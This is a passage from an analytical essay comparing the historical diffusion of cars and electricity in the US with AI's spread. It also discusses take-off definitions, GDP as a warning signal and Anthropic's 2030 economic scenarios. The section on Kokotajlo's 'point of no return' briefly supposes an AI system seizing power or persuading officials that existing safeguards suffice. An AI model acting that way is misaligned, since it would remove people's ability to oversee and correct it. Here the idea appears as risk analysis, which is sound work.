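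States took much longer to follow the code. Utah passed a traffic act based on it in 1931, according to Utah Highway Patrol's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic on Highway*. At the end of 1930, only 22 of the 48 states had a licence law, and only 13 tested drivers. Driving tests took 37 years, from 1914 to 1951, to spread from 10% of the states to 90%.

Missouri issued driving licences for 49 years before it tested any applicants. President Harry Truman, who came from Missouri, complained at a 1946 highway safety conference that anyone in the state could buy a licence for 25 cents at the corner drug store (Weingroff, 2003, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*). South Dakota was the last state to act, passing a licence law in 1954 and adding a test in 1959.

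### How did pedestrians lose the street?

Norton reports that about three-quarters of the people who died in city traffic in the 1920s were pedestrians. Most of these pedestrians were children or young adults, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Herbert Hoover (1929-1933)*.

At first the law largely favored pedestrians. Judges defended the right to walk in the road, and juries usually made the driver pay. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. This vehicle safety standard was proposed 43 years before Congress passed one. Car dealers and other local businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

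Norton argues that the vote frightened the industry into trying to change what people thought streets were for. One method was ridicule. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and "jaywalker" was an insult for someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Car clubs and safety campaigns used it for anyone who crossed the road in the wrong place, and Boy Scouts handed out cards to teach offenders the word. Los Angeles introduced fines for jaywalking in January 1925, but the police at first preferred to blow a whistle at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them.

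The industry also changed accident statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the large manufacturers, sent newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents. It used their reports to decide who was at fault, then sent the results back for publication. Before any forms came back, George Graham, the manufacturer who proposed the service, predicted that pedestrians would be to blame in most cases. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, had noticed a new fashion for blaming 70% to 90% of accidents on jaywalking.

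By 1930, according to Norton, most people who used the streets agreed that they were mainly for cars. People still wanted fewer deaths, but they looked for solutions that left cars alone, such as road-safety lessons in schools, penalties for reckless drivers and better highways. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* describes this approach, which lasted until the 1960s, as based on education, enforcement and engineering, mostly of roads. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) warns against concluding that Americans of the 1920s tolerated road deaths, because they did respond, though not in the ways that later generations would expect.

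Cities then rebuilt themselves around the car. Until the 1960s, state and federal governments saw highways as almost the only urban transport they should fund. Other ways of travelling got worse as a result, leaving many people with no practical alternative to driving.

Some historians give consumers a larger role. Norton cites Scott Bottles's study of Los Angeles, which concludes that the public chose cars over mass transit. The Cincinnati vote gives this view some support, though it is hard to know how people would have voted without the industry's campaign. Either way, people settled who the streets were for while most city families still had no car. In the earlier examples of adoption curves, decision-makers had until 50% adoption to respond, but for city streets the best chance to choose differently may have passed before then.

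### Why did safer cars take until the 1960s?

Truman's 1946 conference produced an Action Program that covered accident records, uniform laws, driver education, enforcement, road design, licensing and publicity. The program had no section on vehicle engineering until 1960. Truman said that Congress and the federal government had been "standing idly by for the last 25 years", but he also said that traffic safety was the states' responsibility.

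The car industry had a lot of influence over safety bodies. In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower set up a committee for traffic safety under Harlow Curtice, the head of General Motors, and groups funded by the car and insurance industries paid most of the salaries of its senior staff. The National Safety Council, a private body whose accident figures nearly everyone used, rejected the charge that industry money had silenced it. It put the industry's contribution at about 6% of its income, and noted that the Hoover conference had made 26 recommendations on safer vehicle design. This defence has some merit, but manufacturers could ignore the recommendations.

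Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, spent years on a bill that set safety standards only for the cars the federal government bought. The House passed it in 1959 and again in 1962, but the Senate didn't agree until 1964. Meanwhile, the insurance company Liberty Mutual and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory built two prototype safety cars, in 1957 and 1961, as part of a ten-year, $250,000 project. The second had 24 major safety features, including a safer steering assembly and a roll bar. Other insurers showed little interest, though their industry had pressed for electrical wiring codes decades earlier.

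Deaths then rose by about 30% between 1961 and 1965. Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, and that November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car makers for designing dangerous vehicles. In March 1966 newspapers reported that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The company's president apologised at a televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller.

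President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress proposals for safety laws on 2 March 1966. On 9 September he signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the first standards by 31 January 1967. After more than forty years of conferences, the federal government went from a proposal to mandatory standards in less than eleven months.

| Change | First law | Registered vehicles that year | When it covered the country |
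| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's licence | 1903 | 33,000 | 1954 |
| Driving test | 1908 | 198,000 | 1959 |
| Safety standards for all new cars | 1966 | 94 million | 1968 models |
| Compulsory use of seat belts | 1984 | 166 million | By 1999, except New Hampshire |

Rules on seat belts took even longer. *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that seat belt use rose from about 11% in 1981 to 68% in 1997, after states began to require it. Exhaust rules were also slow to arrive. Los Angeles had serious smog in the 1940s, but the first federal exhaust limits applied to 1968 models.

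### What does a falling death rate show?

Between 1920 and 1960, deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 80%. Annual deaths still tripled, because Americans drove fifteen times as far.

Nader made this argument to Ribicoff's subcommittee in 1966, after setting it out in the book. By the National Safety Council's figures, deaths per mile halved between 1940 and 1964, but annual deaths per 100,000 people barely changed, from 26.1 to 24.9. The Council's statistician replied that the rate per mile accounts for exposure to the risk, and that nobody had found a better measure. That rate is useful for judging how dangerous a journey is, but a government deciding whether its policy is working also needs to know the total number of deaths. The same problem could arise with AI. If errors per task halve while AI does four times as many tasks, the number of errors doubles.

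The death rate per mile also doesn't show why driving became safer. It fell by about 3.4% a year from 1925 to 1961, before any federal vehicle standards, and by about 3.7% a year from 1966 to 2000. Better roads, better medical care and more experienced drivers probably all helped in the earlier period. Deaths may also have fallen partly because children stopped playing in the street, which was itself a loss.

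Deaths per person are better evidence that something changed after 1966. They had been roughly flat for about 25 years, but by 1997 they had fallen to 16 per 100,000. The CDC attributes much of the decline to safer vehicles and roads after the 1966 laws, along with seat belts and measures against drunk driving. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

The oldest figures are also uncertain. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* says 1923 was the first year with an estimate of miles driven, and puts that year's rate at 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles. The Federal Highway Administration puts it at 21.02. This uncertainty doesn't affect the long-term trend, but the rates for the 1900s and 1910s are rough reconstructions.

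### Was the problem time, evidence or will?

Lack of time can't explain the delay in making cars safer. Hoover's first road safety conference met 42 years before the 1966 Act, and the government wrote the standards quickly once it decided to.

Lack of evidence explains part of the delay, especially early on. In the 1920s, twenty states didn't require anyone to collect data on crashes. A committee of the 1926 conference found the causes of accidents much harder to establish than it had expected, and Roads & Bridges reports that this led to a permanent research committee in 1927. Research on how crashes injure people was still young in the 1950s, so a law passed in 1930 could not have required nearly as much as the 1966 Act did.

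But the evidence was poor partly because the police who collected it were looking for traffic violations, so almost every crash looked like a driver's mistake. John Connor, the Commerce Secretary in 1966, cited a government analysis which found that the drivers who crashed were almost entirely different each year. Taking repeat offenders off the road would therefore have made virtually no difference. Nader added that engineers could prevent injuries before anyone fully understood the causes of accidents, for example by designing a steering column that collapses in a crash.

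From the late 1950s, lack of will seems the best explanation for the delay in federal car safety standards. Engineers had working prototypes of safer cars, and Congress had held years of hearings. But car makers opposed federal standards, officials deferred to the states, and most drivers thought that accidents happened to worse drivers. The people who would have gained most from safer cars were future crash victims, who couldn't organise because they didn't know who they were. The industry already had national associations, advertising budgets and friends in government.

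The same test can help with AI, because extra time solves only one of these problems. If a government needs several years to draft a rule or train inspectors, slower diffusion gives it those years. If it lacks evidence, slower diffusion helps only if someone independent is collecting the right data, and much of the most detailed information about AI's progress comes from the companies that build it. If it lacks the will to act, a longer delay may make things worse, as it did in American cities, by giving the technology's supporters more time to organise and everyone else more time to start depending on it.

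## Did institutions use the slow spread of electricity to adapt?

American institutions used the slow spread of electricity better than that of cars, but only for some problems. Insurers and engineers agreed on a national safety code for wiring in 1897, when electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery. Congress didn't restrain the holding companies that controlled many utilities until 1935, after dozens of them had failed. The federal government also waited until 1935 to set up a programme to bring power to farms, where the slow spread was the problem.

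### How quickly did electricity spread?

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in September 1882. It had 59 customers after a month, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

The table shows how electricity then spread in factories and on farms. The factory figures, from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), are electric motors' share of the power capacity for driving machines. The farm figures count only farms with power from a central station. Most of them come from RE Magazine, which covers electric co-operatives, but those for 1920 and 1929 are approximate and come from a study guide, Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*.

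| Year | Factory drive | All homes | Farms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | Under 5% | – | – |
| 1909 | 25% | – | – |
| 1919–20 | 53% | 35% | 2% |
| 1929 | 78% | 68% | 9% |
| 1935 | – | – | 11% |
| 1940 | – | 79% | 25% |
| 1950 | – | – | 90% |

The factory figures from 1909 to 1929 fit a logistic curve that takes about 37 years to go from 10% to 90%, a little slower than the 30-year curve in the earlier examples.

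The 1950 figure of 90% for farms may be too high. USDA's *Census of Agriculture* found that 48% of farms had electricity in the home in 1945, and that count probably includes farms that generated their own power. A rise from 48% to 90% in five years is possible but steep.

Homes with electricity also came to use more of it. Between 1929 and 1940, the share of homes with electricity rose by about a sixth, while the amount of electricity homes used rose about two and a half times, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. Electrical skills spread early, with the number of electricians in the country growing from about 1,200 in 1880 to 51,000 in 1900 and 213,000 in 1920.

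### Why did factories gain so little before the 1920s?

The economic historian Paul David used the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, to explain why a powerful technology can take decades to raise productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) restates the argument. For about three decades, US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

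In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, regardless of the order the work needed.

Devine describes how electricity changed this arrangement in three stages. The first motors, from 1883, replaced the steam engine but turned the same shafts. In the 1890s some factories began to use "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. A few firms tried unit drive before 1900, but it became the most common method only in the late 1910s and 1920s.

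Factories missed much of the potential gain in the first two stages. Energy was typically only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so a factory that cut its coal use by a quarter lowered its total costs by less than 1%. The bigger gains came from redesigning the factory. With unit drive, managers could place machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey plants, and use overhead cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, summarised reports of factories that had raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

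Engineers knew about the gains two decades before they showed up in the productivity figures. David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to existing factories. It wasn't worth scrapping a steam-powered plant that still worked, so unit drive spread mostly as firms built new plants, and they built many in the 1920s. Cheap power also came late, and electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional utilities' prices fell substantially. Devine adds that unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and that toolmakers were slow to design machines with built-in motors.

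Utilities tried to speed up electrification. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. OpenAI now similarly sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, according to AI as Normal Technology.

David's account partly supports both views of slow diffusion. The productivity gains took four decades to arrive, but then growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries at about the same time. The change was also abrupt for workers. Hours worked in manufacturing rose by 25% between 1909 and 1919, then fell by 5% over the next ten years while output rose by 64%. An official who watched only the productivity statistics would have had almost no warning, but one who read engineering journals could have had about fifteen years, because by 1904 most observers expected unit drive to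 become the norm for nearly all large tools.

David and Wright themselves reject a purely technological explanation of this history. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and after 1920 hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so firms had a strong reason to use labour better. Electricity may also have been too expensive for most factories at first. In that case the capability overhang was small before 1914 and grew when power became cheap. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth* compares the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general productivity bonus from electric power.

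### Why did the wiring rules come early?

Electrical fires were an obvious problem from the start. By 1881 one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. In October of that year the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, published a standard for electric wires and lamps, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999). Other groups wrote their own rules, and by 1895 the United States had five conflicting codes.

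A conference in New York in March 1896 set out to combine them. Crocker attended, along with representatives of insurers, architects, fire engineers, telegraph companies, General Electric and Westinghouse. The organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, sixteen years after the mill fires. An updated version is still in use.

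Insurers had good reasons to act on electrical fires. They paid for fire damage, had records of what caused it, and could charge more for a badly wired building without waiting for a legislature. Manufacturers also had reason to help, since fires scared off customers. By contrast, most insurers showed little interest in safer car designs even in the 1950s.

Slow diffusion made the 1897 national electrical code much more useful. Few buildings had wiring that year, so most electricians learned the trade after the code existed. If the first national code had come in 1920, about a third of American homes would already have been wired without one.

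### Who asked for state regulation?

At first, electricity companies needed a franchise, a city's permission to run wires along its streets. Cities granted these franchises to private companies with little thought of future regulation, according to *Commission Regulation of Public Utilities*, an early survey of utility laws.

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, was the main campaigner for change. In 1898 he proposed that states cap each utility's prices and grant it a monopoly in return. Knowledge Problem's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* explains that Insull expected the deal to make borrowing cheaper, and preferred state regulators to city politicians or city ownership. Most other utility heads disagreed at first.

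Nine years later, on 9 July 1907, Wisconsin became the first state to give a commission power over utility prices, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*. The law required "reasonable" rates, and the state gave the job to its existing railroad commission. Almost all the other states had followed by about 1920, according to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*. Utility regulation therefore reached almost every state in roughly thirteen years, whereas driving tests took fifty-one years to reach every state.

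The industry's support probably contributed a lot to the speed of state regulation. In the traditional explanation, as the economist Werner Troesken describes it, states acted because unrestrained competition worked badly in a natural monopoly, an industry in which a single supplier is cheapest. Insull's campaign suggests that utilities also expected to benefit. Economists still disagree about whether the regulation helped customers.

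State regulation also helped end the slow spread of electricity. David and Wright argue that it freed utilities from control by individual towns, which made it easier to raise money for large regional networks. Those networks supplied the cheap power that factories needed for unit drive.

### Why did the federal government wait until the 1930s?

Much of the investment in regional networks went through holding companies, which owned shares in many local utilities. Some holding companies charged their own utilities excessive fees, took money from the profitable ones to buy more, and took on dangerous debts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*. A state commission could cap a local utility's prices, but it had little power over an owner in another state.

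The Federal Trade Commission began to investigate in 1928 and soon declared the holding company structure unsound. Its inquiry filled 84 volumes. After the 1929 stock market crash, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities failed, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. Insull's empire collapsed in 1932, and he fled the country. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935, seven years after the first official warning. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) treats the Act, along with much other New Deal legislation, as a direct response to Insull's real or alleged misdeeds. The inquiry gave Congress evidence, but only the collapse made Congress act on it.

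The slow spread of electricity to farms gave nobody useful time to adapt. Utilities rarely ran lines more than a mile or two beyond a town, and they estimated the likely profit from each farm first. A 1921 General Electric map sized each state by its access to electricity, and most of the prairie and western states appeared as slivers. In 1935, 11% of American farms had central station power, compared with about 90% in Germany and Japan. If the government had kept waiting for utilities to find farms profitable, many farmers would probably have gone without power for decades more.

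That year, fourteen years after the map, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which financed power lines, mostly through farmer-owned co-operatives. The share of farms with central station power more than doubled in under five years. But according to the agricultural census, a third of the farms close to a distribution line in 1940 had no electricity at home, and nearly a quarter still had none in 1945. Some farmers may not have been able to afford the wiring.

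### How do cars and electricity compare?

The table compares car crashes with two of electricity's problems. It leaves out farms, where the harm was the lack of the technology.

| | Car crashes | Electrical fires | Utility prices and finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First visible harm | Road deaths, over 1,000 a year by 1909 | Mill fires, by 1881 | Problems with city franchises, by 1898 |
| First effective rule | Driving test, Rhode Island, 1908 | New York insurers' standard, 1881 | Wisconsin price regulation, 1907 |
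| What prompted it | Fast cars on shared streets | Insurers' losses | Insull's campaign and political reformers |
| Comprehensive rule | Federal vehicle safety act, 1966 | National Electrical Code, 1897 | Federal holding company act, 1935 |
| What prompted it | Rising deaths, Nader's book and the General Motors scandal | Five conflicting codes | The collapse of holding companies |
| Years from harm to comprehensive rule | 57 | 16 | 37 |

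Some of these dates are debatable. The first effective car rule would come later if a driving test in one small state had little effect, and the starting date for utilities is when a prominent businessman asked for reform. Moving these dates by a few years wouldn't change the order of the last row.

The two electricity columns cover the same country and the same slow technology, yet one comprehensive rule took more than twice as long as the other, so something besides the speed of diffusion must explain the difference. One likely explanation is who bore the harm. Insurers lost money on every fire, whereas the harm from bad utility finance fell on scattered customers and investors, and the harm from crashes fell on future victims.

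### What can two American cases tell us about AI?

These two cases show that slow diffusion doesn't always lead to timely adaptation, and that good rules can arrive before most people use a technology. But we can't infer from two cases how often this happens or how long it usually takes.

Cars and electricity aren't independent cases, because they spread through the same states in the same decades, under the same Congress and through the same Depression. Nearly everybody eventually adopted both, so they can't show what happens when institutions prepare for a technology that few people end up adopting. The speed of diffusion also depends on the country as well as the technology, as the German and Japanese farms show.

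AI also differs from electricity in that nobody has to run a new wire to each office that uses it, though it does need data centres. Electric motors went from under 5% of factory drive capacity to just over half in about twenty years. If AI's share of US work hours keeps growing at its recent pace, it will go from 6% to half in nine or ten years. The comparison is loose because work hours and motor capacity are different measures, but it suggests that AI could spread about twice as fast.

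The economist Anton Korinek argues that people should prepare for AI now because steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years". He makes this argument in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which introduces a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, an AI developer.

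The electricity record mostly supports Korinek's conclusion. The holding company law came seven years after the first official warning, Wisconsin's price regulation nine years after Insull's speech, the farm programme fourteen years after the map, and the wiring code sixteen years after the mill fires. If "a few years" means three or four, only the New York insurers' first standard would have been in time. But institutions weren't working as fast as they could during those years, and the 1966 car safety act took less than eleven months after the president proposed it.

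Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more reassuring lesson. They want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, including electricity. Electricity's history fits quite well with their advice to concentrate on deployment. Insurers, state commissions and the farm programme worked on how people installed, priced and paid for electricity, without needing to slow down the engineers. But instant deployment of AI weakens the comparison. Electricity reached one street at a time, so a city could learn from a neighbour's mistakes before its own wires went up.

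The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with electricity. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. History can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether AI is comparable to electricity. If AI agents can take over whole jobs, the better comparison may be the 1920s, when the gains from electricity finally arrived together.

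Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a powerful technology's social effects to be largely unpredictable, so they prefer institutions that can react quickly to ones that rely on forecasts. State utility regulation is a good example. It solved one problem in 1907, but it also helped utilities raise money, which helped the holding companies that Congress had to regulate in 1935 to grow.

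## Can economic statistics give early warning?

Economic statistics can confirm that AI has had a large effect, but they will probably give little warning of it. The US figures in late 2026 are consistent with AI changing the economy slowly, with a much faster change just beginning, and with the most powerful AI never leaving the companies that build it. A few measures could distinguish these cases earlier than growth figures, but the most useful ones aren't official statistics.

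### What counts as a slow take-off?

People who study AI risk use "take-off" for the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined its speed by how long it lasts. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he counts a take-off as slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on world output instead, in which a take-off is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

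Even a "slow" take-off of this kind would be extremely fast. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, while a world economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first because weaker versions of a powerful AI system are easier to build and should already be very valuable. If he is right, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, would rise sharply before AI became overwhelming.

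How much warning that gives depends on how fast AI's output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is people's output plus AI's. The table shows the results of this model when people's output stays constant.

| AI's output multiplies each year by | Economic growth in each of the four years before the first one-year doubling | Total over the four years |
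| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | 1%, 2%, 9%, 33% | 1.5-fold |

The boundary between slow and fast take-off is therefore a tripling each year. Even at that rate, AI adds only 2 percentage points to growth four years before the doubling, and officials could easily mistake that for a good year. Growth of 7% would be hard to miss, but by then the doubling would be about three years away.

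In a reply to the post, someone who appears to be Christiano raises their probability of a fast take-off from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that probability on take-offs close to the boundary, and treats AI revenue as the biggest question. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy, the take-off will very likely be slow. Todd estimates that revenue was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026, which is well above the boundary, but revenue is a rough guide to output and growth that fast rarely lasts.

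Growth may also arrive less suddenly than the model predicts. If people and AI make each other more productive, they produce more together than they would separately, and GDP starts to rise earlier. Christiano thinks this effect will be large. The other side of the exchange thinks it is small enough to ignore, but says it would consider a slow take-off likely if it changed its mind.

Regulation could also keep AI's effects from showing up in GDP. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that governments might stop AI from changing housing or medicine while very strong AI tools exist elsewhere. One commenter points out in reply that GDP didn't reveal computers replacing typists either, and asks which statistics would have.

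### Could the point of no return come before growth?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the most important event may happen before economic growth rises at all. He calls this event the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come when an AI system seizes power, but people might also lose control gradually and much earlier.

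Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, but perhaps of different ones. An AI system that automates much of the economy needs one set of skills, and an AI system that wins a political struggle needs another. Each set arrives at its own date and takes its own time to have an effect. Written as an equation, the argument is:

W = (P + p) - (G + g)

P is the year when AI gains the capabilities that could cause a point of no return, and p is how long those capabilities take to cause it. G is the year when AI gains the capabilities that could cause faster growth, and g is how long those take to cause it. W is the number of years of warning that growth figures would give.

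Suppose AI could speed up growth from 2028, but firms take eight years to use it widely, so growth rises in 2036. More dangerous capabilities arrive in 2031 and lead to a point of no return in 2032. W is then minus four, meaning the statistics move four years too late. If firms needed only two years, growth would rise in 2030, two years before the point of no return. Slower diffusion lengthens g and may leave p unchanged, so it can eliminate the warning that people expect it to provide.

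Kokotajlo gives several reasons why p might be short. To speed up the whole economy, firms must design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. Automating many jobs also requires AI that is cheaper than people, but a political faction could afford a single system that costs a million dollars a day. An AI system might not need to take power. If officials already doubt the people who call for more safeguards, it only has to help persuade those officials that the existing ones work. Countries might also keep their best AI secret during something like a cold war.

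Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy, and it is loose because European states had been building ships and armies for centuries.

The essay answers several objections:

- **GDP is at least easy to measure.** Kokotajlo prefers a vague measure of the right thing to a precise measure of the wrong thing, and suggests watching for smaller failures that people can learn from, wider awareness of risk and how many projects are at the frontier.
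- **Profitable uses of AI should come first.** Kokotajlo partly accepts this, and agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better signal than GDP. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, likewise proposes share prices and forecasting platforms.
- **There are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe.** Kokotajlo replies that growth speeds up only once AI has automated an unusually large share of tasks, say 30%, and that by then AI may also be able to do something irreversible.

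Kokotajlo's argument is weakest in the last exchange, because the 30% is a guess and nobody knows which tasks a takeover would require. But Kokotajlo accepts that growth might rise before the point of no return, and argues only that nobody should count on it. That seems right when the danger is a loss of control. Employment figures are more useful than GDP to a clerk who might lose a job, because they can worsen while GDP rises.

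One way around the problem is to measure what AI could do. A report for Open Philanthropy defines take-off speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This measure doesn't depend on diffusion, but no statistical agency publishes it.

### Why do productivity figures lag?

Productivity, or output per hour of work, should respond to AI sooner than GDP does, since it isn't affected by how many people are working. But measured productivity follows a J-curve, falling at first and rising later, because official statistics mostly count the work of reorganising firms as a cost rather than an investment.

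Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $10 million of services a year. For one year, five of them stop serving customers and redesign the work around AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls by 5%. If the new procedures are worth $500,000, the firm's true output hasn't changed, but statisticians count only the sales. The next year all 100 employees serve customers again, and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than it was at the start. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms invest and too high when the investment pays off.

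Small amounts of unmeasured investment could hide all of AI's productivity gains so far. AI saves 2.2% of work hours, or about 53 minutes of a 40-hour week. If workers spend that time learning to use AI and changing their procedures, measured productivity doesn't rise.

Unmeasured investment has been large before. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who named the productivity J-curve, estimated that counting the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software would raise the level of US productivity in 2017 by about 16%.

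The economist Diane Coyle describes other measurement problems. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses free digital services and work that customers now do for themselves, such as booking a holiday online. If somebody uses a free chatbot to write a letter instead of paying a solicitor $200, GDP falls by $200. Statisticians also struggle to adjust prices for changes in quality. They often measure the output of public services by the cost of providing them, so a school that teaches better with the same staff may appear no more productive.

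Extreme progress in one part of the economy can also barely show in total output. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged, the same purchases cost 55% as much as before, and output rises about 1.8-fold. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, output rises 2.0-fold.

Revisions add to the delay. Quartz (2026) reported in June that US productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter, down from a first estimate of 0.8%. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025, which raised average productivity growth since the last recession from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Part of the improvement therefore appeared in the statistics almost two years after it began.

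### What do the latest growth figures show?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth had been 2.2% in the second quarter. One fast quarter doesn't mean much, because growth can change sharply within a year. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

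Part of the growth comes from building AI, which counts towards GDP before the AI does any work for customers. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment hadn't grown so quickly since 2020. The direct effect on GDP is smaller than these rates suggest, because GDP excludes imports. When a data centre buys a $1,000 imported chip, investment and imports both rise by $1,000, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP.

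Productivity growth looks less unusual. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives annualised growth of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the whole year at 2.1%, almost exactly the average since the last recession. The later increase in the GDP estimate will probably raise the productivity figure too, but even an extra percentage point on the quarter's annualised rate would add only about a quarter of a point to growth over the year.

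### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how little can be learned about 2030 from 2026 economic statistics. Its model, built at Anthropic, uses assumptions about AI's abilities, adoption and effect on tasks to forecast the US economy at the start of 2030. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
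| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | -0.5% | -3.9% | -21.5% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Cognitive employment means management, professional, sales and office jobs. At 15.4% growth the economy would double in about 4.5 years, so even the extreme scenario wouldn't quite reach the pace of Christiano's "slow" take-off by 2030.

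All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues conclude that today's muted effects fit both a modest outcome and the beginning of an extreme one. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

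Direct measures of AI use would distinguish the scenarios sooner than GDP would. The model starts with AI affecting 1.4% of tasks. By the end of 2027, its adoption curves reach about 2% in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. A good survey could distinguish 2% from 7.5%, but it would have to count tasks rather than people who have tried AI.

Even in 2030, it would be hard to tell the modest scenario from no AI at all using growth figures. If annual growth typically varies by 1.3 percentage points around its average, detecting a 0.4-point rise with reasonable confidence takes about 42 years of data. The substantial scenario's extra 3.4 points would be detectable within a year, but by then cognitive employment would already have fallen by 4%.

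The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, robots and the effect of data centre construction on demand. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

### Do Nordhaus's tests point to a break?

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", after which growth would rise rapidly as computers and AI improved. Nordhaus proposed six tests, which look for:

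- capital that easily replaces labour;
- faster productivity growth;
- a rising share of income for capital;
- more capital for each unit of output;
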